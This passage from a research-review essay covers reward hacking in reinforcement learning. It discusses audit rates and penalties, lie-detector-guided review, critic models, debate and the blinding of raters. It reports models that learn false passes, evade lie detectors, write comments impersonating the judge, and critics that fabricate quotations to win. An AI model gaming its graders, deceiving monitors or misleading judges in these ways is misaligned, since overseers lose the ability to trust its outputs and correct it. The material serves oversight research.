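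That study also tested a monitor that was wrong 10 percent of the time, and the model still learned the trick in one of three runs. The study attributes this to a penalty too small to offset the gain from using the trick, given the cases the monitor missed. Excluding flagged answers from training was less effective than penalizing them. But penalties from inaccurate monitors hurt the model's programming more, because they were also applied to honest answers.

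### Checking the results against the break-even penalty

The break-even arithmetic mostly explains why random audits failed even though Wang's 5 percent audit succeeded. On a scale where an accepted answer earns 1 and an ordinary failure earns 0, the reflected penalty is 1. At an audit rate of 33 percent, the break-even penalty is about 2.0, so an accepted error still earned 0.34 on average. At 28 percent, the break-even penalty is about 2.6, and an accepted error earned 0.44.

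Several other runs used larger penalties. In the table, penalties are on the same scale, and "normalized" means that training divided advantages by the group's standard deviation.

| Random audits | Rate | Break-even penalty | Penalty used | Normalized | False passes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, single answers or whole prompts | 33% | 2.0 | 1 | Yes | 36–56% |
| Countdown-Code, whole prompts | 28% | 2.6 | 1 | Yes | 50% |
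| Countdown-Code, single answers | 28% | 2.6 | 2.6 | No | 15% |
| Countdown-Code, single answers | 28% | 2.6 | 6.1 | No | Under 1% |
| LeetCode, single answers | 40% | 1.5 | 4 | Yes | Under 2% in one run, 14% in another |
| LeetCode, whole prompts | 40% | 1.5 | 4 | Yes | Over 30% |

Without normalization, the results match the arithmetic fairly well. In the one run with exactly the break-even penalty, false passes fell slowly, from about 25 to 15 percent. At break-even, a false pass earns the same average reward as an ordinary failure, so training discourages it only on prompts where some other answer earns more. To remove an existing habit of false passes, a developer should probably set the penalty well above break-even.

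The break-even calculation can fail under normalization. The penalty in the last row was well above break-even, yet the trick persisted. When an audit covers a whole prompt and every passing answer is false, dividing by the standard deviation makes a penalty of 4 equivalent to a penalty of 1. Each audited prompt then discourages the trick exactly as much as each unaudited prompt encourages it, so random audits would have to cover more than half of such prompts, whatever the penalty. Auditing single answers avoids part of this problem, which fits the better results in the row above.

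Lowest-first auditing succeeded with a penalty of only 1 because it checked every passing answer on some prompts and none on others. The prompts it skipped were those where each false pass had the smallest advantage.

### What weighting costs in accuracy

The Countdown-Code runs with a penalty of 6.1 used inverse-probability weighting. A caught false pass earned

$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} = -5.94$$

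An unaudited one still earned 1.2, so the average was −0.8, the same as if the researchers had audited every answer and applied the reflected penalty.

This removed false passes but left the models 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points less accurate than the lowest-first models on 1,000 held-out problems, depending on the run. The length limit cut off some of their answers, but they still trailed by 4.5 to 5.9 points among finished answers.

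The reason seems to be noise. The weighted method is designed to give the same average reward as a full audit, but it adds randomness. The full audit came within about two points of lowest-first auditing in all three runs, though lowest-first auditing used 28 percent as many checks. In Wang's experiment, the weighted correction ended less than two points below full verification, but that task was easier and had one very common exploit.

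Normalization makes weighting much less effective. Suppose four of eight answers are false passes, the other four are ordinary failures, and a random audit catches one false pass. The caught answer gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught false passes get +0.59 each, because the large penalty lowers the average they are compared with. In the one run that combined weighting with normalization, 19 percent of answers were still false passes at the end.

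A different weighted method corrects the advantages for a whole prompt after normalization, so a large penalty cannot distort them in this way. In Countdown-Code, it reduced false passes to between 0.4 and 2.2 percent, but held-out accuracy was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with lowest-first auditing. In the LeetCode environment, where accuracy barely varied between methods, Li and colleagues found no detectable difference.

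They also tried an adapted version of projected audit correction, and false passes rose to 65 percent. The original version had broken the model within one step. Moya and colleagues' success with a smaller model may therefore not carry over to other training set-ups.

### Small budgets and other limits

Lowest-first auditing also has a minimum useful budget. In the LeetCode environment, auditing 20 percent of passing answers kept false passes to 0.1 and 0.3 percent in two runs. Auditing 10 percent left them at 40 and 45 percent, because the audited prompts were too few to outweigh the encouragement of false passes on the rest.

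A larger penalty helped only temporarily. When a caught answer earned −11.5 instead of −2.5, false passes fell to 2 percent about halfway through training, which would have made the penalty look effective to a developer who stopped watching then. They rose to 10 percent by the end of training and reached 45 percent within ten steps when the researchers continued the run. Multiplying the audits' effect on the advantages by 3.1 after normalization worked better. In the one run that used this method, with a 10 percent budget, false passes ended at 0.04 percent.

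A developer can partly predict such failures before training. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts and added up the advantages that false passes would receive under each audit plan. They predicted that the trick would disappear if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. This was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 predicted in advance. The size of the total was less informative, since a more elaborate plan had a more negative total than lowest-first auditing but did worse in training.

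These results come from two programming environments, models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and mostly 40-step runs. The researchers did not test whether the trick returns in longer training runs. Their deep checks were programs that took little compute, and they treated these checks as reliable.

### Sending suspicious answers to better reviewers

A developer can sort answers by how suspicious they look instead of by difficulty. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a version called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). The detector is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer, and estimates whether the answer is a lie. Flagged answers go to an expensive reviewer who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap reviewer who is easily fooled.

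The data were about 65,000 conversations in which the model had information it might have reason to hide, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app had recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened. The reviewers were simulated by a fixed rule that gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 to a true answer and −1 to a flagged lie, then converted the points into preferences between paired answers. The cheap reviewer therefore chose an unflagged lie over the truth 73 percent of the time.

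Using a detector to choose which answers get an expensive review can catch far more lies than auditing the same number at random. Suppose 10 percent of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector flags 80 percent of the lies and 5 percent of the honest answers. Reviewing every flagged answer and labeling the detector's training data would take about 18,000 expensive reviews in total. If the developer reviewed that many answers at random instead, they would catch 15 percent of lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 on average, more than the truth. With the detector, a lie would earn −0.4 on average.

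This comparison, which follows a formula by Cundy and Gleave, assumes that the model does not learn to evade the detector, but in their experiments it often did. After GRPO training against detectors that caught less than about 70 percent of lies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lied in more than 85 percent of its answers, and nearly all the lies escaped the detector used in training. Training against detectors that caught more than 90 percent of lies produced mostly honest models. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also helped. Training on fixed pairs of answers helped too, probably because the model could not try out new wordings and see which earned a reward.

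The detector relied partly on surface cues. It gave the original lie a probability above 99.9 percent of being false. When the researchers wrote a false answer full of words common in truthful ones, such as "unfortunately", that probability dropped to 7 percent.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. With a detector set to catch 99 percent of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for the smallest model to 14 percent for the largest. This decline with model size was clear only for detectors that caught at least 80 percent of lies, and the largest model was run only once per setting.

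Fourteen percent is still a lot of undetected lies, and part of the improvement came from where the models started. Larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning, and a limit on how far training could move them kept them near that starting point. But their reward models became better at learning the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies when detectors were weaker, so I hesitate to extend the trend to training runs that change a model more.

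The method also depends on a close match between the detector's training data and the answers it will judge. At a setting that caught 90 percent of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues report these shares of honest answers that the detector wrongly flagged:

| Detector's training data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the answers | 0.3% | 1.9% |
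| Other datasets | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

Reviewers would have to check 1,900 of 100,000 honest answers from the Qwen model in the matched case and at least 43,000 in the mismatched one, which defeats the purpose of routing. The same problem arose when a detector trained on other models' text judged a model's own answers. In that setting, a sensitive detector flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful answers.

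A cheaper variant rejects every flagged answer without review. When the detector was sensitive, this variant produced about as many undetected lies as the full method. But without review, no one corrects the detector's false flags, and each one trains the model against giving an honest answer.

### Whether targeting creates a new pattern to learn

A model can learn during training to exploit an uneven audit rate. If a developer audits half of the hard answers and none of the easy ones, an error in an easy answer keeps its full reward if it passes the ordinary check. The seriousness of this problem depends on how easily the model can shift its errors from one group of answers to another.

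Strata based on subject area are relatively safe because the user chooses the subject. Strata based on how many answers pass are less stable. If a trick spreads to most of a prompt's answers, more of them pass, and lowest-first auditing moves that prompt toward the back of the queue. This happened in the LeetCode runs where caught answers earned only the reward for failure. The share of false passes in prompts with at least 12 of 16 passing answers rose from about half to over 80 percent. The eight prompts with the fewest passing answers then contained no more false passes than eight random ones. In a run that started from a later checkpoint, lowest-first auditing with a 20 percent budget left 31 percent false passes even with the reflected penalty, though the same budget had been enough from the earlier starting point. Lowest-first auditing seems to work best before a trick spreads widely.

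Suspicion scores are the easiest to exploit, since a change in wording can move an answer from flagged to unflagged. The lies that escaped the SOLiD detector are the clearest case. *Steering RL Training* describes a similar but more tentative case, in which a model's programs grew unusually long during a run. The model judge monitoring them was less accurate on long answers and let false passes through.

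The usual reply is to keep a minimum random audit rate in every stratum. Ao and colleagues require one for their method of choosing between service systems, because no weighting can correct for a group of cases that nobody audits. If the developer in the opening example sets that minimum at 5 percent for easy answers, it takes 45 of the 100 checks and leaves 55 for hard answers. The audits would then catch about 24 errors, compared with 40 if all 100 checks went to hard answers.

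The minimum audit rate's effect on training depends on the penalty. At a 5 percent rate, the break-even penalty is 19. With a penalty of 1, an easy error that passes the ordinary check would still earn 0.9 on average, so the audits would barely affect training. They would still help the developer notice if more errors began passing the ordinary check. If false passes rose from 5 to 20 percent of easy answers, the 45 audits would find about nine errors instead of about two, and the developer could raise the rate.

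The same holds for answers that a lie detector does not flag. Taken at face value, the points in the SOLiD experiments give 2 for a lie that always evades the detector and 1 for the truth. If reviewers also checked a random 5 percent of unflagged answers, a lie caught by these checks would have to score −18 for lying to do no better than the truth on average. With the original score of −1 for a caught lie, they would have to check a third of unflagged answers.

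A very low minimum rate also makes estimates noisy, because each audited case represents many others. In the analysis by Ao and colleagues, lowering the minimum from 10 to 1 percent raises the worst-case limit on the number of evaluations about a hundredfold, though the real increase would usually be smaller.

The evidence that a minimum rate protects training is weak. One Countdown-Code run by Li and colleagues combined a 10 percent minimum with higher rates for prompts that had few passing answers. It ended with 0.3 percent false passes, and its held-out accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with the same weighted method at a uniform rate. But Li and colleagues did not do a matching run without the minimum, so the improvement may have come entirely from the uneven rates.

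None of these studies trained models both with and without a minimum audit rate, and none had human experts spot-check a model's answers by subject during training. Such a trial in medicine or law would also have to drop the assumption that every audit costs the same. Hard questions probably take experts longer, and experts may miss more of the errors in them, so deep checks could be slowest and least reliable in the strata that need them most.

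## Critic models that assist the evaluator

An expert auditing a hard answer can spend most of the time finding an error rather than confirming it. A critic model searches for errors and gives the rater or judge specific objections to check. In the drug example, a critic might write that the fourteenth study found the opposite of what the answer reports. The rater then opens that source instead of two random ones, and three minutes is enough to check the objection. Length and neat headings affect the rating less because the rater no longer has to guess where to look.

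Whether this flattens the detection pattern depends on which errors the critic finds and on what the rater does with the criticism. Let *c(z)* be the share of wrong answers with cue *z* in which the critic points out the error and the rater confirms it. If the rater also keeps looking for errors as before, and the critic's misses are unrelated to the rater's, the detection rate becomes

$$d_c(z) = 1 - (1-d(z))\,(1-c(z))$$

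| Who checks | Caught, plain | Caught, polished | How often polished errors pass, relative to plain ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A alone | 80% | 40% | 3 times |
| A with a critic that finds 70% of both kinds | 94% | 82% | 3 times |
| A with a critic that finds 70% of plain and 90% of polished errors | 94% | 94% | Equally |
| A with a critic that finds 90% of plain and 50% of polished errors | 98% | 70% | 15 times |
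| A repeats the verdicts of that last critic | 90% | 50% | 5 times |

A critic that finds 70 percent of both plain and polished errors narrows rater A's detection gap from 40 points to 12. But polished errors still pass three times as often as plain ones, so in the toy model of training they would take over just as fast. To remove the reward for polish, the critic has to be best at finding the errors that the rater is most likely to miss. A critic that is fooled by polish can raise both detection rates and still strengthen the incentive to polish. If rater A stops looking and repeats the critic's verdicts, the errors that pass will be the ones the critic misses.

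### Critics trained on planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. So that they would know where the errors were, they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

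The tests used planted bugs and natural ones that ChatGPT had made itself. Raters preferred the model's critique to a person's 63 percent of the time on natural bugs and more than 80 percent of the time on planted ones. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers did.

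Both models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. People who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. These assisted reviewers caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself and invented fewer. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, which suggests that the bugs they missed were largely ones CriticGPT had missed.

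The natural bugs cannot show whether critics find what people overlook, because a person had already caught every one of them. In a more direct test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, since the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

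All of these results concern detection. Nobody trained a model on critic-assisted ratings and checked whether it made fewer errors or just different ones. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test but say it is too expensive, and they warn that critics may add consistent biases of their own to the ratings.

### What people do with the help

A later study shows how assistance can replace a rater's judgment instead of adding to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked online participants to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Some had help from an AI fact-checker, which showed its search results, quotes from sources, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence, depending on the group. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5 percent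 of them.

Participants who saw the searches and quotes but no verdict were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for those without help. The quotes raised accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when the fact-checker had reached the right verdict. When it had reached the wrong one, participants who saw the quotes were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for those without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

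Participants who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the fact-checker was right, at 84 to 86 percent. When it was wrong, they adopted some of its mistakes and did significantly worse than people without help, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A critic that points to a passage and leaves the verdict to the rater therefore seems safer than one that gives its own verdict.

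In a later round, participants from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all sentences was 82.7 percent, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Quotes no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full set of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were alone.

People also have trouble spotting a model judge's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in a model judge's output on teaching videos and had experts review it. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs.

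In a method called debate, a rater hears two models argue for opposite answers instead of hearing from one critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

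After reading a debate, judges picked the right one of two statements 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 percent before. Random guessing would have given them about 50 percent, so the gain over guessing was about 8 points, not 16. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. This comparison is weak because the researchers assigned the model the false answer in some sessions and the true one in others. Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

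In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants who saw opposing arguments did no better than those without help, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments. Neither study measured whether raters' misses depended less on how an answer looked.

### Critics for model judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a model judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Test suites and answer keys determined which solutions were actually correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its own solution and there was no critic.

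The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. "Checks" is the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the solution itself while a critic was present.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 97–98% |
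| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 25–53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, false passes fell by 7 to 10 points and wrongful rejections stayed about the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because a simpler judge prompt cut the first pairing's gain to 7.3 points.

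The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge checked 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but mostly summarized the critic's opinion once it had one. Because there were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together, the study doesn't show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a rewritten account by the same researchers that adds a math setting, distinguishes success from failure by whether the judge reaches a minimum level of capability.

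Where the critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The similar scores suggest that the critic's pattern of errors had largely replaced the judge's, even though these judges did check, but they do not prove that the two made the same mistakes. The replacement improved the verdicts because the critic was the better classifier, but it would not make errors harder to predict if the critic's errors also followed a strong pattern.

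Adding rebuttals to a single critique changed at most 6 percent of verdicts and did not improve the score. But the solver never trained on these verdicts, so it could not have learned which errors a critic misses.

### Training against an opposing critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the solver did train. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The solver started slightly below the judge's level on these problems and soon passed it.

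In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The researchers collected eight verdicts per solution and rewarded the solver with the share that were favorable. In another version, a critic first wrote a short critique of the solution, which the judge also saw. If six of the eight verdicts favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles under different prompts, and training improved it at both. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that used them as the reward.

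| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also reads an opposing critic | 74.7% | Stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The 2-point gain is based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent probability that the critic version has the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

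The more important difference is what happened after the peak. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall and so cannot stop in time. To follow the judge during training, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{C_{+}W_{-} - C_{-}W_{+}}{\sqrt{(C_{+}+C_{-})(W_{+}+W_{-})(C_{+}+W_{+})(C_{-}+W_{-})}}$$

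*C* counts correct solutions and *W* counts wrong ones, with a plus for those the judge accepts and a minus for those it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge no better than chance scores 0. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of them along with 10 of the 25 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.58. If the judge later accepts 74 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.94 while the coefficient falls to 0.34. In the runs without a critic, reward likewise rose while the judge got steadily worse. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

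The solver that trained without a critic found a very effective surface cue: comments impersonating the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

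With a critic, the impersonation did not become established, though the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and these criticisms convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of verdicts.

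This is the best evidence that a critic can keep a model from exploiting how its answers look, but it is indirect because Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's overall accuracy, not its detection rate for each cue. When they repeated the experiment on a smaller set of problems, the solver's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions. If so, a model could learn tricks from a few exploitable prompts that work on almost any question.

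In further runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The solver then exploited the judge faster, and a single critique protected it less. Adding a rebuttal by the solver brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with one critique. A rebuttal had made no difference in early tests with the normal judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found.

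### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

A critic rewarded for winning has the same incentive to mislead the judge as the solver does. Kenton and colleagues first told their critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Asking for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behavior.

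Without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length, writing longer critiques until it won on almost all problems. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized critiques that ran over. All three limits worked about equally well, although at 150 words the critic began using bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The researchers believe that players trained this way will exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them.

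Even with a limit, the critic beat the weakened judge, which was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose critic increasingly misled the judge during training. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of its math problems. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected a growing share of correct ones, although the solver's accuracy still rose.

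That combination could arise if the critic's objections lower the reward for every solution to a problem by the same amount, because each solution's advantage over the group average then stays the same. It also fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that wrongful rejections mostly delay learning. The harm would be greater if the objections lowered the rewards for some correct solutions more than others, since training would then favor whatever style was least affected.

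Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the harder problems in their own study, which left the solver and the critic more to learn. The judge's strength probably matters too. Wells and colleagues' critic misled a stronger judge more slowly, and bluffing worked in Kenton and colleagues' runs mainly when they had weakened the judge.

The critic may also have to keep learning. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. But a fixed critic worked well in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), in which the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal-proof questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The group then calculated how accurate the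 solver would be if it submitted whichever of several solutions the judge scored highest.

On the programming questions, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. When the judge also read a critique, the same selection raised accuracy. Also choosing the most damaging critiques did not measurably improve accuracy further, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

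Both results can be right. Selecting from 50 existing solutions can only favor tricks that the solver already uses occasionally, and an ordinary critique may be enough to expose those. Over a long training run, the solver can develop habits that were almost absent at the start, and a fixed critic cannot adapt to them. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that training the critic may help only once the solver has learned to get past a fixed one. Kenton and colleagues give few details of their runs with fixed critics, so differences between the critics could also explain the discrepancy.

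A critic can detect an error and still fail to convince the judge of it, and training a critic to persuade a judge of the truth is difficult. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correct verdicts, using true labels, and it quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When its reward depended on convincing the judge, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

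### False alarms and other costs

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a model that reported on a nodule in medical scenarios left out a second, critical finding every time. A separate critic that looked for omissions recovered all of them. This is encouraging because a flat d(z) does not protect against omissions. However, every critic sometimes objects to correct work. On 24 similar scenarios with no second finding, this critic raised three false alerts, or about 12 percent, but it did not make up a second critical finding in any of them.

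Even a low rate of false alarms produces many false objections when most answers are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 70 of them along with 12 percent of the 900 correct ones. Of its 178 objections, 108 are false. A rater who accepts every objection will reject 108 correct answers to catch 70 wrong ones. If raters dismiss false objections as often as the *EduPanel* experts disagreed with planted errors, they will still reject about 60 correct answers.

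OpenAI now runs a successor to CriticGPT in daily use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, since engineers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

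If a real bug would take up 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 in confusion, the critic should comment only when it assigns at least a 37.5 percent probability to the bug being real. Engineers changed their code after 53 percent of the reviewer's comments.

Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance in training, where a check should catch as many errors as possible and false alarms are acceptable. They warn, however, that a model trained hard against an over-sensitive check may become overly cautious or stilted. They therefore treat the critic that supplies rewards and the reviewer that people read as separate designs. When human raters read critiques while producing training labels, the developer needs a critic that catches many errors and raises few false alarms. No study has found the right balance for that case, and McAleese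 and colleagues also left the question open.

Training the critic also takes computing time and data. Kenton and colleagues used roughly half of each batch to train the critic, which left half for solving problems. They had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so accuracy took more steps to peak. The two roles may interfere with each other because they share one model, but giving each its own model would double the memory needed.

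Word limits also have a drawback, because some errors take longer to explain than others. "Source 14 reports the opposite" takes five words, but a subtle flaw in a long proof may need more than 150. McAleese and colleagues mostly tested short programs and did not study bugs spread across many lines. A model trained under a strict limit might learn to put its errors where a brief critique cannot expose them, so that the evaluator is misled by complexity instead of polish. Nobody has tested this.

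### Errors that author and critic share

The formula at the start of this section assumed that a critic's misses are unrelated to the rater's. Another problem is that a critic built on the same model as the author may share the false belief that led to an error, and so accept the error. OpenAI uses one model to both write and review code, and Kenton and colleagues used one model as both solver and critic in their experiment. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered a larger share of known bugs in human code than in the model's own code. Engineers also acted on 46 percent of its comments on model-written changes, compared with 53 percent for human-written ones. The two kinds of code may differ in other ways, so shared blind spots are only one possible explanation.

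Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that check the same false claims. If the first accepts a share $p_1$ of them, the second a share $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

One study compared 15 open models, mostly by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. In one version of this test, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8 and 8.9 percent respectively. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for models from different families.

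The formula shows why using a critic from a different model family helps so little. If a judge and a critic each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8 percent of false claims get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a critic that accepts only 10 percent of false claims reduces it to 6.3 percent. A more accurate critic from the same family can be better than a less accurate one from another company. In these tests both models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that mistakes may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

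Pairing each claim with its opposite can reveal some errors that two models share, even when the truth is unknown. For example, the paired claims might be that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses every case in which both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Developers can reduce some shared misses by changing how a critic reads. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, observed that ordinary model critics of math solutions tend to repeat the solution's reasoning and then approve it. They had a model critique each step, then either critique it again from a different angle or look for flaws in the first critique. For about 14 percent of the wrong steps kept for training, the first critique had approved the step and the second pass corrected that judgment.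 A 7-billion-parameter critic trained on such examples, and then with reinforcement learning, found errors better than GPT-4o.

Models also overlook errors because the errors appear in their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own answers that they do correct when someone else presents them, with an average blind spot rate of 64.5 percent. Showing the answer to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work should reduce this problem. That may be partly why critics based on the solver's own model worked as well as they did in math and code.

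A fresh copy of the model does not help when the model lacks the knowledge or has a bias that affects every reading. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals in which one had a planted flaw. They favored specific detail, openness about procedure and conventional practice, even when the flaw was in those features. A judge and a critic with this same preference would both pass a wrong answer that was detailed and well documented. A model trained against them could learn to use these features as a new surface cue.

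The most promising remedy is to give the critic information that the author did not use. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole code base and run the program. A critic for the drug answer would need to open the fourteenth study. If it relies on memory, and the model's memory of the study is wrong, the critic will accept the author's mistake.

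## Hiding formatting and citations from raters

Blinding removes surface cues from answers before raters see them. If a program strips the headings and bold type from every answer, for example, raters can't be more lenient with some answers because of that formatting.

How much hiding formatting and citations helps depends on why the rater misses errors. A rater might catch 80 percent of errors in plain answers and 40 percent in polished ones. If the polish itself distracts the rater, removing it should raise the lower rate to 80 percent. If the polished answers contain subtler mistakes, the rater will still catch only 40 percent of them. If the layout was helping the rater follow the answer, the rate could fall below 40 percent.

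### Five ways to hide a cue

Here is a short version of the drug answer, citing two invented trials:

> **Is it safe?**
> Yes, for most people. **Do not take it if you have kidney disease.** Two trials found no effect on blood pressure (Ortega 2019; Lindqvist 2021), although the second may have been too small to detect one.

| Method | What the rater reads | What the rater loses |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the markup | The same words without the heading or bold type | The emphasis on the kidney warning |
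| Rewrite in one style | "The supplement is safe for most people without kidney disease. Two trials (Ortega 2019; Lindqvist 2021) found that it did not affect blood pressure." | The doubt about the second trial |
| Cut to a fixed length | "Safe for most people, but not with kidney disease. Two trials found no effect on blood pressure." | The doubt and the citations |
| Mask the citations | The same answer, with "source" in place of each trial's name | Any way to look up the trials |
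| Split the work | One person judges the answer without its citations, and another compares each claim with its source | A view of how much the advice depends on each trial |

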